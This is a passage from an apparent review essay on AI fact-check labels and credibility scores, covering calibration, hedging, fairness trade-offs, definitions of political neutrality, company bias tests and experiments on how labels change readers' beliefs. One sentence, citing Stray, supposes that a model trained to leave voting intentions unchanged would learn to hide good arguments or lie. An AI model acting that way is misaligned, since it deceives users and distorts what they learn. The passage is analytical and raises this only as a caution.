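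The researchers ranked answers by the model's confidence and rewrote the least confident ones to sound uncertain, varying the share they rewrote from none to all. If low confidence had picked out the errors, raters would have done best when the researchers hedged only some answers. In most cases, raters did best when either every answer or none was hedged, and the gain over no hedging was typically below 0.02. The models' confidence often did not distinguish wrong answers from right ones, so hedging by confidence put many warnings on correct answers.

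The finding is tentative for human readers because the raters were language models, whose judgements agreed only moderately with those of 19 students in a check on 40 maths problems. The raters did benefit from new information. When a stronger model checked each claim in an explanation and marked the doubtful ones, scores on two sets of factual questions rose by 0.03 to 0.09. This suggests that a label with a specific fact, such as "the recall notice lists one model", would help readers more than a label with only a statement of confidence, such as "we are fairly confident".

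Warren and colleagues ran a much larger test with people. In June 2025, 5,151 US adults each saw a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a medicine. The answer was right or wrong at random. Most participants also saw a randomly assigned indicator of high or low confidence, which was a word, a percentage or a sentence about sources. They then rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.77 with high confidence and 3.62 with low, and the difference was about the same for right and wrong answers.

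Because the researchers assigned confidence at random, the indicators contained no information about accuracy. The experiment measured how strongly people react to stated confidence, not whether calibrated confidence helps them. Participants rated right answers about 0.15 points higher than wrong ones, and high confidence added another 0.15. These results suggest that if every right answer had carried high confidence and every wrong one low confidence, the gap would have been roughly 0.3 points. That is still small on a five-point scale, and no real labeler knows exactly which of its answers are wrong. People might react more strongly if they had time to learn that the indicators were accurate.

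When the researchers revealed that an answer was wrong, participants also lost more trust in the chatbot if the indicator had shown high confidence.

Hedging can make a correct label less persuasive. In Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues' *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), 304 participants rated factual claims and opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, read an AI response and rated them again. Their ratings moved toward the AI's position by an average of 10.6 points when the response contained hedges such as "I'm not sure", 15.6 when it was plainly worded and 13.2 when it used emphatic words such as "undoubtedly". The label "false" may therefore be more persuasive than "undoubtedly false".

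The AI was always right about the factual claims, so hedging made accurate corrections less effective, and the study couldn't test whether hedging would have protected people from wrong ones. Together with the results from Zhu and colleagues, this finding is still a reason not to hedge every label as a precaution, because readers would be slower to accept correct labels and might not get much better at spotting wrong ones.

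### Labels with no outcome to check

Calibration requires an outcome to compare with the score. Fact-checkers can usually supply one for "false", even if they sometimes disagree. Analysts can check a "bearish" tag against later share prices. Labels such as "biased" and "important" have no agreed outcome. If a labeler scores a newspaper column as 80% likely to be biased, no later event will show whether it was. The probability has no clear meaning until someone defines the event it refers to.

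One proposal is to predict the judgement of a named panel instead. The label might read, "We expect 80% of a panel of 50 randomly chosen US newspaper readers to call this column biased." The operator can test this by showing the panel a random sample of columns. Across the columns with an 80% prediction, about 80% of the panel's answers should be "biased". The test is meaningful only if the operator fixes the panel's membership and the exact question in advance. The Community Writer already does something similar when it predicts whether X's raters will find a note helpful, and the raters' votes soon show whether the prediction was right.

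A predicted share of 50% could still mean either that the labeler has good evidence the panel would split evenly, or that it can't tell whether most of the panel would say yes or no. A range distinguishes the two, since "45% to 55%" is a confident prediction of a split and "5% to 95%" is close to an abstention.

The same approach could improve verdicts on factual claims. When professional fact-checkers agree with each other only 59% of the time, "about two in three fact-checkers would rate this false" may be a better label than "false".

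But a panel label shows only what certain people would think of the column, and many readers want to know more than that. Shoppers, shareholders and Tarnwick's employees would probably judge it differently. Even if a labeler predicted each group's answers with perfect calibration, the operator would still have to decide whose judgement to show.

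## What does it mean for a label to be neutral?

An operator who has to choose between the judgements of shoppers, shareholders and employees may hope for a label that favours none of them. People call such a label neutral, but they use the word in at least five ways.

| Meaning | A label is neutral if |
|---|---|
| Value-free | it contains no value judgement |
| Same standard | the labeler applies the same rules to every side |
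| Equal error rates | the labeler makes mistakes equally often on every side's posts |
| Acceptance | people with opposing views approve of it |
| Equal effect | it moves readers on every side by the same amount |

No label is value-free. "The recall covers one model" states a fact, but somebody had to decide that the Tarnwick post was worth checking, that the number of models mattered more than the number of injuries, and how bad a false flag is compared with a missed falsehood. Banning opinionated words doesn't solve this because, as Stray argues in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), framing can mislead people even when every statement is true. The value-free ideal is still useful for comparing wordings, since "This post spreads panic about a recall" contains more of the labeler's opinion than "The recall covers one model" does.

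Applying the same standard to everyone is easier, and an operator can test it by changing a post's author and checking whether the label changes. But a rule can treat everyone identically and still favour one side. Suppose a labeler marks every claim "unverified" unless an official document supports it. Tarnwick writes its own recall notices, so its claims would usually avoid that label. A customer whose lid flew off yesterday has only a photograph, so their claim would be marked "unverified".

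Requiring a label to affect both sides equally can be unfair when they start from different beliefs. Suppose 60% of one party's supporters and 20% of the other's believe a false claim, and an accurate label persuades half of the believers in each group to stop believing it. Belief falls by 30 percentage points in the first group and 10 in the second. To make the effects equal, the operator would have to weaken the correction for the first group, where the false belief is more common.

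Having no effect on readers' opinions would be a poor test of neutrality. Stray points out that developers could train a model to leave people's voting intentions unchanged, but it would learn to hide good arguments, or even lie, whenever the truth might change someone's mind. A shift in opinion therefore doesn't prove bias, but it is a reason to find out what caused the shift, especially if labels on many topics all move readers toward the same party.

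### When one side posts more falsehoods

Suppose party A's supporters write 1,000 posts, 30% of which are false, and party B's supporters write 1,000 posts, 10% of which are false. A labeler flags 80% of the false posts and 5% of the true ones in each group.

| | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| False posts | 300 | 100 |
| True posts | 700 | 900 |
| False posts flagged | 240 | 80 |
| True posts flagged | 35 | 45 |
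| All flags | 275 | 125 |
| Share of flags that are right | 87% | 64% |

This labeler has equal error rates for both sides, but each has grounds to complain. A's supporters get more than twice as many flags as B's. More than a third of the flags on B's supporters are wrong, compared with about one in eight of those on A's.

Fixing either complaint creates a new one. If the operator gave each side 200 flags, at least half of B's flags would be wrong, because B has only 100 false posts. If the operator instead made B's flags right 87% of the time while still catching 80 false posts, the labeler could wrongly flag only about 12 of B's 900 true posts, or 1.3%, but it would still wrongly flag 5% of A's true posts. An honest poster on side A would then be almost four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as an honest poster on side B.

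A better labeler could shrink these gaps, but it could rarely remove them. Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) gives the reason in a formula, which for labels becomes

false-flag rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × recall

Each measure is calculated separately for each side's posts. Precision is the share of flags that are right, and recall is the share of false posts that the labeler catches. If both sides have the same precision and recall but different base rates, their false-flag rates must also differ. This assumes that the labeler makes some correct flags and some false ones. A labeler that never flagged a true post would have a false-flag rate of zero for both sides, even if it missed many false posts, which is an argument for a high threshold.

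A similar conflict affects credibility scores. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that scores can meet three conditions at once only if both sides have the same proportion of false posts or the predictions are perfect. The scores must be calibrated on each side, the average score for false posts must be the same on both sides, and the average score for true posts must also be the same on both sides.

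The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Let p be a side's base rate, x the average score of its false posts and y the average score of its true posts. If the scores are calibrated, a side's average score equals its base rate:

p × x + (1 − p) × y = p

Rearranging gives y ÷ (1 − x) = p ÷ (1 − p) when x is below 1. So if x and y are the same for both sides, p must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect, with x at 1 and y at 0. In the example above, suppose false posts on both sides have an average score of 0.80. Calibration then requires an average of about 0.09 for A's true posts and 0.02 for B's. A's honest posters therefore look more suspicious than B's, even though the scores are calibrated.

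Both results came out of a dispute about software that US courts used to predict which defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had rated Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. The developer replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups, and the proofs show why both sides could be right.

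Posters and readers have different complaints about labels. Someone who posts a true claim wants to know how likely it is to be wrongly flagged, while a reader who sees a flag wants to know how likely the flag is to be right. An operator usually can't make both figures equal across the two sides, but can publish both for each side.

The proofs also assume that every post is either true or false and that somebody knows which, which is often not the case for political posts. If fact-checkers are harsher on side A, some of the gap between 30% and 10% comes from the fact-checkers, and a labeler that matches their verdicts will reproduce that part of the gap. Renault and colleagues found that Grok and Perplexity rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often, but that finding alone therefore can't establish bias or rule it out.

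### Choosing which posts to check

A labeler can be right every time and still give readers a distorted picture. Suppose supporters of A and supporters of B each publish 1,000 posts, and 20% of each side's posts are false. The labeler checks a random half of A's posts and a random tenth of B's, and flags every false post it checks. It will flag about 100 of A's posts and 20 of B's. An auditor who examined every flag would find no errors, but a reader who counted the flags would conclude that A's supporters post falsehoods five times as often as B's.

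Labels can fall unevenly on the two parties without anyone intending it. The Community Writer starts with posts that readers have asked about, and users from both parties questioned Republicans' posts more often. They may have done so because those posts were more often false, in which case the checks were well directed. If they had other reasons, the labels would exaggerate the difference between the parties. To find out, the operator could check a random sample of posts from each side, including posts that nobody questioned.

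A labeler can reasonably check the same share of each side's posts, or check posts in proportion to their audience. If A's posts have five times as many views, the second rule means checking more of A's. That may protect the most readers, but it gives A's supporters more flags. The operator has to choose a rule and should publish it, because readers can't work it out from the labels.

Abstentions can create the same distortion. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, point out that a model which refuses only one side's political requests can be biased as a system. Each refusal may look harmless on its own. A labeler that gives verdicts on A's doubtful posts but marks B's "unverified" could favour B without ever giving a wrong verdict.

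### Is political neutrality impossible?

Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as not favouring some viewpoints over others, and argue that nobody can fully achieve it. Any policy of neutrality promotes values such as tolerance and civility. A moderate view is also a political position, so moving to the centre doesn't help. Staying silent tends to favour whichever side is stronger. Nobody can confirm that a policy is neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and its makers' intentions are hidden.

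The people who select an AI model's training data and rate its answers can pass their biases on to it. Models' answers also vary somewhat at random, so a model that is neutral on average can still give a particular person a biased answer.

Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes how researchers had six models write roughly 148,000 texts on 107 political issues, then compared the texts with the positions of Sweden's parties. The models usually ended up near the middle and favoured no single party, though Grok deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender. This is evidence that the models are moderate, but it would be evidence of neutrality only if the middle of Swedish politics were itself neutral, which a Swede who wanted large changes in either direction could reasonably deny.

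These arguments are strong against the value-free ideal but weaker against the other meanings. An operator can check whether a labeler applies the same rules to both parties without knowing where the political centre is. Random variation is a reason to test a labeler many times rather than give up on testing. Silence may favour the stronger country in a war, but it is less clear who benefits when a labeler does not call a newspaper column biased.

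Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and they propose eight ways to approximate it. In a single response, a model can refuse, avoid the question, present all reasonable views or disclose its slant. A whole system can give every user the same answer, match each user's views or disclose its general leaning. Society can also have many AI systems with different leanings.

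Each option has drawbacks. Refusal is fair but unhelpful. Presenting every reasonable view makes answers long and can lend weak views too much credibility, and somebody has to decide which views are reasonable. Avoidance can introduce a slant by accident. For example, if someone asks what share of a budget should go to schools and the model replies with the current share, the reply may look like an endorsement.

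Some of the options also conflict. Stray cites research in which models gave different answers in Armenian and Azerbaijani when asked which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to. Readers on each side might approve of the answer in their own language, but the models did not apply the same standard to both.

### Acceptance as a definition

Stray agrees that an AI system can't be value-free, but argues that neutrality should mean treating people who disagree in a way that aims to keep the trust of all of them. The model is Wikipedia, whose editors aim for text that the main parties to a dispute would accept as an accurate account of their views, even if they still disagree with each other.

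In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a measurement. They use the average approval that two opposing groups give each response, s₁ and s₂, on a scale from 0 to 1. They first discard any response if another one would raise one group's approval without lowering the other's. From the rest, they choose the response with the smallest gap, |s₁ − s₂|. Without the first step, a response that both groups hated equally would count as perfectly neutral.

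The researchers tested the definition on 7,434 people in the US. Each participant gave their position on four of 20 disputed issues, such as abortion and gun control, and rated one AI response on each issue. They didn't know which model had written each response. Some responses were a model's default answer, some argued for one side, and some were "balanced", with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs.

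Balanced responses averaged 0.68 approval from the more conservative side of each issue and 0.69 from the more liberal side. One-sided responses scored about 0.75 with the side they supported but below 0.5 with the other. GPT-5.4's default answers scored 0.60 with conservatives and 0.72 with liberals. Every issue had at least one response that scored above 0.60 with both sides. It is therefore realistic to aim for acceptance across a political divide, at least for answers of a few paragraphs.

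Neutrality is harder to achieve on some issues than others. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced response than for one that took their side. The researchers attribute such drops to people's disapproval of any mention of the opposing view, which no rewording could fix.

The main objection is that a label can win approval without being true. The experiment used policy questions, where people disagree largely about values, but a labeler also has to judge facts. If A's supporters disapprove of every correct flag on A's false posts, the most acceptable labeler might be one that doesn't flag them. Stray and colleagues expect approval to push answers toward accuracy instead, because people also object to misleading arguments from their opponents, but they leave the question for future research. Community Notes is closer to a real test because it requires approval across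 viewpoints for notes about facts.

Someone also has to decide who counts as a side. Stray would include positions that many people hold or that could affect many people, which would usually exclude the view that the earth is flat. Stray and colleagues suggest identifying groups from opinion data, so that any sufficiently large group with similar views is included. The operator would still have to choose how many groups to include, and that choice determines which minorities are left out.

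Another objection is that treating unequal groups equally can preserve the advantage of the stronger one. Stray and colleagues reply that their measure gives a small group as much weight as a large one, and that people often disagree about which group has more power. This is a reasonable answer for minorities that the operator recognises as a side, but not for other minorities.

### How AI companies measure neutrality

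OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with five questions on each of 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model grades the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully than the other, and refusing to answer without good reason. OpenAI holds that a model may adapt its tone to the user, but the slant of the question should not change its reasoning, coverage or facts.

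The two GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30% lower than their predecessors. Strongly worded liberal questions distorted answers more than strongly worded conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias, but this figure is a poor measure of bias in political answers, because most conversations are about other things.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of requests from opposing perspectives. For example, a pair could be a request for an essay supporting a Democratic health policy and a request for one supporting a Republican health policy. A pair counts as even-handed if the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Separate scores measure how often a model mentions opposing views and how often it refuses.

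Across 1,350 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. In Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), the newer Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 95% and 96%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the 2025 answers, including its own, so Anthropic repeated part of the grading with GPT-5, which agreed with Sonnet on even-handedness 92% of the time. Some of the disagreement was about what "even-handed" means. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

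Good results on Anthropic's test don't guarantee balanced answers to ordinary questions. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) describes a *Washington Post* test in which models answered more than two dozen political questions, with a 30-word limit on each answer. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, while Gemini presented both sides in more than 90%. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% and both sides in 57%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

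Claude's results on the two tests are compatible, because a model can write equally good essays for both parties on request and still lean one way when nobody asks for a side. OpenAI said it could not replicate the *Post*'s findings, and Anthropic objected that Claude usually has more room for context. Anthropic's objection is fair for a chatbot but weaker for a labeler, because many labels are no longer than 30 words.

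| Test | What it measures | Closest meaning of "neutral" |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opinions, uneven coverage and other faults across slanted questions | Value-free; same standard |
| Anthropic | Equal quality of help for opposing requests | Same standard |
| *Washington Post* | Whether short answers argue for one side or both | Value-free |
| Stray and colleagues | Approval from people on both sides | Acceptance |

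None of these tests measures whether error rates are equal for both sides or whether readers on both sides change their minds equally. Comparing error rates would require claims from each side with known answers, and most of the questions in these tests have no agreed answer. A company that uses one of these models to issue verdicts would therefore need a separate test. OpenAI also left out web search and source selection, which are among the easiest ways for a slant to enter a label.

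Stray and colleagues criticise the companies for using a single liberal-conservative scale and not asking people on each side what they think. In their own data, opinions on labor unions and the death penalty had little connection to that scale. They also call the companies' methods opaque, but this is less true of Anthropic, which published its dataset and grading instructions.

Another problem with paired requests is that the evidence may be stronger on one side. A model that supports an accurate claim strongly and a false one weakly may lose points for being uneven. Anthropic separately instructs Claude to be accurate, but the even-handedness score doesn't measure whether it is.

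### False balance at the *Los Angeles Times*

False balance means giving a weak view the same standing as a strong one. The *Los Angeles Times* published an example in March 2025, one day after launching Insights, its tool for adding AI-written opposing views to opinion pieces. The columnist Gustavo Arellano had argued that the city of Anaheim should not forget its history with the Ku Klux Klan, a white supremacist organisation. Insights added a note that local histories occasionally presented the 1920s Klan as a product of "white Protestant culture" responding to social change, rather than as "an explicitly hate-driven movement".

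Many readers took this as a defence of the Klan, and the newspaper removed the note. But the sentence had ended with the words "minimizing its ideological threat", which Arellano later pointed out were missing from much of the coverage. In TheWrap's *The LA Times Has ‘Moved On’ From AI-Driven Bias Meter*, managing editor Hector Becerra said the note did not defend the Klan but was so awkwardly written that people misread it. According to Futurism, Arellano did not think the tool's claims about the Klan were exactly wrong either.

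A better wording would have been "Some local histories understate the danger of the Klan's ideology by presenting it as a response to social change," which contains the same information but puts the criticism first. Even this version would have been a strange addition to the column, because it supports Arellano's argument. The tool was supposed to supply different views, and no good one was available. Requiring an opposing view for every column applies the same standard to everyone, but the rule needs an exception. The labeler should abstain when the only available opposition is not credible.

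Insights stayed on other opinion pieces, but a separate "bias meter" that the owner wanted never launched. Benton (2025), in *There's another reason the L.A. Times' AI-generated opinion ratings are bad*, objects even to accurate political ratings because they make columns less persuasive by making it harder for readers to change their minds. A conservative who sees a "left" tag may dismiss a good argument before reading it, and a liberal may do the same with a "right" tag. If both react equally strongly, the tags meet the equal-effect definition of neutrality but still do harm. Benton's claim is plausible but needs experimental support.

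### Accurate words that take a side

Anthropic wants Claude to prefer neutral terms to politically loaded ones "where possible". The word "regime" shows why that qualification is necessary. Suppose an AI summary of a news article reads, "The regime has closed two newspapers." "Regime" can refer to any system of government, but in news reports it usually implies that the rulers are authoritarian or illegitimate. If they took power in a coup and have never held an election, that description is fair, but their supporters will still object to it. "Government" sounds milder, but the rulers' opponents may object that it makes the rulers look legitimate.

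Neither word is value-free, but the operator can at least use them consistently. One rule would be to write "regime" for every government that has never faced a competitive election, including governments friendly to the operator's own country. An auditor could then check whether the labeler follows the rule.

Replacing the word with the facts behind it is more informative: "The military government, which took power in a coup, has closed two newspapers." Readers can check this version, and both sides would find it harder to call false. It still involves choosing which facts to include, and the government's supporters might ask why the summary mentions the coup but not the previous government's corruption. It also needs more space than a one-word tag allows.

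If someone else's post says "The regime has closed two newspapers" and the closures happened, the labeler would be wrong to call it "false", however loaded the word "regime" is. Tagging the post for slant might be reasonable if the labeler would also tag posts that call the same rulers "our liberators". A labeler that judges only facts should check whether the newspapers closed and ignore the word "regime".

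## How do AI verdicts and credibility scores change what readers believe and share?

Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers show people a series of headlines, usually half true and half false, and randomly choose who sees labels beside the headlines. Participants then say whether they believe each headline or would share it. Because the labels are assigned at random, any difference between the groups that is too large to be luck is an effect of the labels.

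Warnings from human fact-checkers are effective in such experiments. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) describes one by Martel and Rand with more than 14,000 Americans. Warnings on false headlines reduced belief in them by nearly 28% and sharing by roughly 25%. Even among people with little trust in fact-checkers, the warnings reduced sharing by more than 16%.

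But those warnings appeared only on false headlines. A real labeler also flags some true ones, so researchers need a measure that counts the effects on both true and false headlines. The usual one is discernment, the share of true headlines people believe minus the share of false headlines they believe. Sharing discernment is the same calculation for headlines people would share.

A labeler can be right most of the time and still lower discernment, the gap between belief in true and false headlines. Suppose readers without labels believe 60% of true headlines and 15% of false ones. A labeler flags 80% of the false headlines and 30% of the true ones, so it is right about 75% of an even mix. If half of the readers who would have believed a flagged headline stop believing it, and belief in unflagged headlines doesn't change, belief falls to 51% for true headlines and 9% for false ones. The gap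 narrows from 45 percentage points to 42.

| | Belief in true headlines | Belief in false headlines | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 60% | 15% | 45 points |
| With labels | 51% | 9% | 42 points |

The false flags do more damage than the correct flags do good because far more people believed the true headlines to begin with. Under these assumptions, labels lower discernment whenever

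false-flag rate ÷ recall > belief in false headlines ÷ belief in true headlines

In the example, the left side is 0.375 and the right side is 0.25. If readers had believed 40% of the false headlines, the same labeler would have raised their discernment from 20 points to 27. So the same labels can improve discernment among readers who are easily fooled while reducing it among those who aren't.

### An early test of ChatGPT

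In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 40 political headlines to 2,159 people in the US. They asked some participants whether they believed each headline and others whether they would share it. They randomly assigned participants to see no fact-checks, fact-checks written by people, fact-checks from ChatGPT 3.5, or a button that revealed ChatGPT's fact-checks.

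ChatGPT was good at recognising false headlines but bad at confirming true ones.

| | ChatGPT said true | ChatGPT was unsure | ChatGPT said false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

The human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 percentage points for belief and 9 for sharing. Belief discernment was 4.5 points lower among participants who always saw ChatGPT's fact-checks than among those who saw none, though the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 10 points to a gain of about 1. The experiment doesn't prove that ChatGPT's labels did overall harm, but it makes a large benefit very unlikely.

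The harm is clearer in particular cases. Belief in the four true headlines ChatGPT called false fell by 12.75 points, and belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.12. Weighted by the number of headlines, these two effects account for about 3.5 of the 4.5 points (4/20 × 12.75 + 2/20 × 9.12). ChatGPT's 18 correct "false" verdicts had no significant effect on belief.

Human fact-checks hardly changed belief in false headlines either, and worked mainly by raising belief in true ones by 15.6 points. This suggests that confirming true posts can be as useful as flagging false ones, at least when readers are already suspicious. ChatGPT confirmed only three of the 20 true headlines, and Community Notes can't provide this benefit because X doesn't allow confirming notes to be displayed.

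Of the 15 headlines that ChatGPT rated "unsure", 13 were true, so a reader who took "unsure" as a sign that a headline was true would usually have been right. But the rating significantly raised belief only in the two false ones. Operators who add an "unverified" label should test how readers interpret it, because readers may not see it as neutral.

ChatGPT's verdicts raised willingness to share by 11 points for true headlines it confirmed, but also by about 10 points for false headlines it was unsure about.

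The comparison with human fact-checks is imperfect because participants knew when a fact-check came from ChatGPT but not when it came from a person. ChatGPT 3.5 also had no web search and is long obsolete. The more lasting question is whether readers do better when the labeler is more accurate.

### Readers follow right and wrong verdicts alike

AI verdicts and credibility scores do change what readers believe and share, according to experiments that varied the labeler's accuracy. In *Understanding the Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) used 40 health headlines that most people found hard to judge. Participants saw verdicts from earlier participants and from a fictitious expert. Some also saw an AI's prediction of whether the headline was real or fake.

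When the AI was always right, belief discernment was 1.04 standard deviations higher than without it, which is a very large effect. An AI that was right 80% of the time raised discernment by 0.37 standard deviations. One that was right 55% of the time gave no improvement. (The 80% version used GPT-3.5, so even that generation of model could help when the headlines suited it.)

Participants had little ability to tell the AI's correct predictions from its wrong ones. With the AI that was 80% accurate, their discernment was 0.73 standard deviations higher than that of people without AI on headlines the AI judged correctly, and 0.76 lower on headlines it got wrong. This AI improved discernment overall because it was right four times as often as it was wrong.

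*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) found much the same with a far better model. In two studies, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, questioned a chatbot about each headline, and rated it again. The chatbots ran on GPT-5.1 with web search and began each answer with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable. Their verdicts were correct for roughly 80% to 91% of headlines, depending on the bot, the study and whether the headline was true.

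| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, study 1 | Change in trust, study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, bot said true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, bot said false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, bot said false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, bot said true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

Calling a true headline false lowered trust in it about as much as calling it true raised trust, so a bot that always answers true or false would raise average trust in true headlines only if it were right about more than roughly half of them. Study 1's figures imply that a bot with 85% accuracy would raise trust in true headlines by about 0.65 points and lower trust in false ones by about 0.60. ChatGPT 3.5 confirmed only 15% of true headlines, so it could not have raised trust in them this way.

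The "unverifiable" label lowered trust in false headlines by 0.49 points in the first study and 0.66 in the second. It lowered trust in true headlines by 0.63 points in the first study but raised it by 0.19 in the second. In the ChatGPT experiment, "unsure" had the opposite effect on false headlines. The wording might explain the difference, since "unverifiable" sounds like a criticism of the claim and "I don't have any information" sounds like a limitation of the model, but neither experiment tested this.

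The measured shifts in trust are probably somewhat larger than the real effect. Participants rated each headline twice within a few minutes, and no control group gave a second rating without using a chatbot in between. Some participants may have changed their answers because they thought they were supposed to. The chatbots also had to cite fact-checking sites where possible, and many of the headlines came from those sites, so the chatbots would be less accurate on posts that nobody had checked.

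### Does it matter whose label it is?

One study used two chatbots to test whether people ignore verdicts from a labeler on the other political side. One bot could search only left-leaning news outlets and the other only right-leaning ones, and each had instructions to reflect the matching ideology. Participants saw examples of the outlets in advance, and most noticed which way each bot leaned.

Whether participants shared the bot's politics made little difference. In the first study, where everyone used both bots, trust in false headlines fell by a similar amount either way. The bot's politics did matter for true headlines that were far from a participant's own views. For example, a conservative would gain less trust in a true headline that favoured Democrats if a bot that seemed far to the left confirmed it than if a bot that seemed moderate did.

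In the second study, 89% of liberals chose the left-leaning bot and 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. The right-leaning bot was slightly less accurate, particularly on true headlines. A partisan labeler's errors may therefore do more damage than any refusal by the other side to listen to it.

Readers may react more to which AI wrote a fact-check than to the fact that an AI wrote it. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks made beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. Grok's political reputation and famous owner may explain the difference.

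*AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (Hegemann, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,450 Republicans used a simulated social media feed. Fictional users in the feed endorsed real statements by Donald Trump, most of them false. Some posts carried a label from an AI, independent fact-checkers or Community Notes. AI labels reduced engagement with false posts most reliably, while labels from independent fact-checkers had no reliable effect.

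Overall, labels reduced engagement with misleading posts only slightly, by 1.8 percentage points from 57.5%, or about 3% in relative terms. This is far less than the 25% fall in sharing that Martel and Rand measured. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Hegemann combined reactions, reposts and comments, so a comment calling a post nonsense also counted as engagement. Still, the gap is a reason not to expect effects from headline surveys to carry over to a busy feed.

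AI labels can also influence readers more than experts do. In their first experiment, Lu and colleagues estimated by regression that the odds of judging a headline correctly were about 2.1 times as high with a correct AI prediction as with none, but only 1.3 times as high with a correct expert as with a wrong one. When the researchers said they had verified the experts' qualifications, these figures were 2.2 and 1.8. But the experts were wrong half the time by design, more often than real doctors would be, which may have taught some participants to discount them.

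The AI also influenced participants indirectly, by changing the verdicts of earlier participants, which later ones could see. On a real platform, someone who sees a false "misleading" tag and ten replies repeating it may mistake them for eleven separate pieces of evidence.

Some claims about AI's authority are stronger than the data support. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025) randomly divided 1,000 people into four groups and had them rate 21 political headlines for accuracy and shareability from 0 to 10. One group saw no labels, one saw ChatGPT's credibility assessments, one saw bias labels from Ground News, which classifies news by political leaning, and one saw the Ground News labels with left and right reversed.

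The title is only half right. ChatGPT's labels increased willingness to share the most, but Ground News labels increased perceived accuracy slightly more. ChatGPT's clearer advantage was consistency, since its labels had similar effects across political groups while Ground News was less persuasive to conservatives. (Counts of likes and shares had no significant effect on either rating.)

Participants gave the highest accuracy ratings to headlines that ChatGPT labelled accurate and the lowest to those it labelled inaccurate. This doesn't show how much the verdicts affected the ratings, because ChatGPT apparently gave each headline a fixed verdict. ChatGPT would probably have labelled an implausible headline inaccurate, and readers who never saw that label would probably have rated the headline low too. Assigning verdicts at random would isolate their effect, though the researchers would have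 to tell participants afterwards which verdicts were fake.

The two kinds of label are also hard to compare because Ground News labels show political leaning and ChatGPT's show credibility. A reader could sensibly ignore "leans left" when judging accuracy. Every type of label raised the average accuracy rating compared with no label, but that is an improvement only if the headlines deserved higher ratings. The increase may mean that any official-looking label makes a headline seem vetted.

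### Explanations and highlights

Explaining a label should help readers reject it if it is wrong. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, tested this with labels for political slant. They asked 124 people to classify news articles as left, centre or right, first alone and then after seeing GPT-4o's classification with a short or a detailed explanation. They counted a classification as correct if it matched the usual leaning of the article's publisher.

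Participants' agreement with the AI rose from 61% to 72%, but their agreement with the reference standard stayed at 47%. On articles where the AI matched the reference, participants' matches rose from 68% to 76%. On the others, they fell from 26% to 18%. The AI matched the reference only 49% of the time, so the gains and losses cancelled out.

Participants also became about half a point more confident on a seven-point scale, whether the AI's classification matched the reference (0.46) or not (0.45). An explanation can apparently be just as reassuring when it supports a wrong label.

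Detailed explanations were more persuasive than short ones. People changed their classification after 37 of 186 detailed explanations and 14 of 186 short ones, so the odds of a change were about three times as high with a detailed explanation. With only 51 changes, the true ratio could be much smaller or larger. The detailed and short explanations also came with different classifications for eight of the 60 articles, but the result was similar without those articles.

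Calling these classifications wrong may be too strong, since a left-leaning publisher can print a neutral article. But the study raises a problem for anyone who uses human judgements to check an AI. Participants agreed with each other more after seeing the AI's answers, so their extra agreement was not independent evidence that the answers were right. People who build a reference standard should therefore give their own verdict before they see the AI's.

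Another approach is to mark the biased words and let readers judge them. *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (Hinterreiter et al., 2026) compared six designs with 214 participants. People read nine short statements about Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, with one of the designs or none. They then read six statements about abortion with no help and clicked on the words they considered biased. This second stage tested whether they had learned anything they could use without the label.

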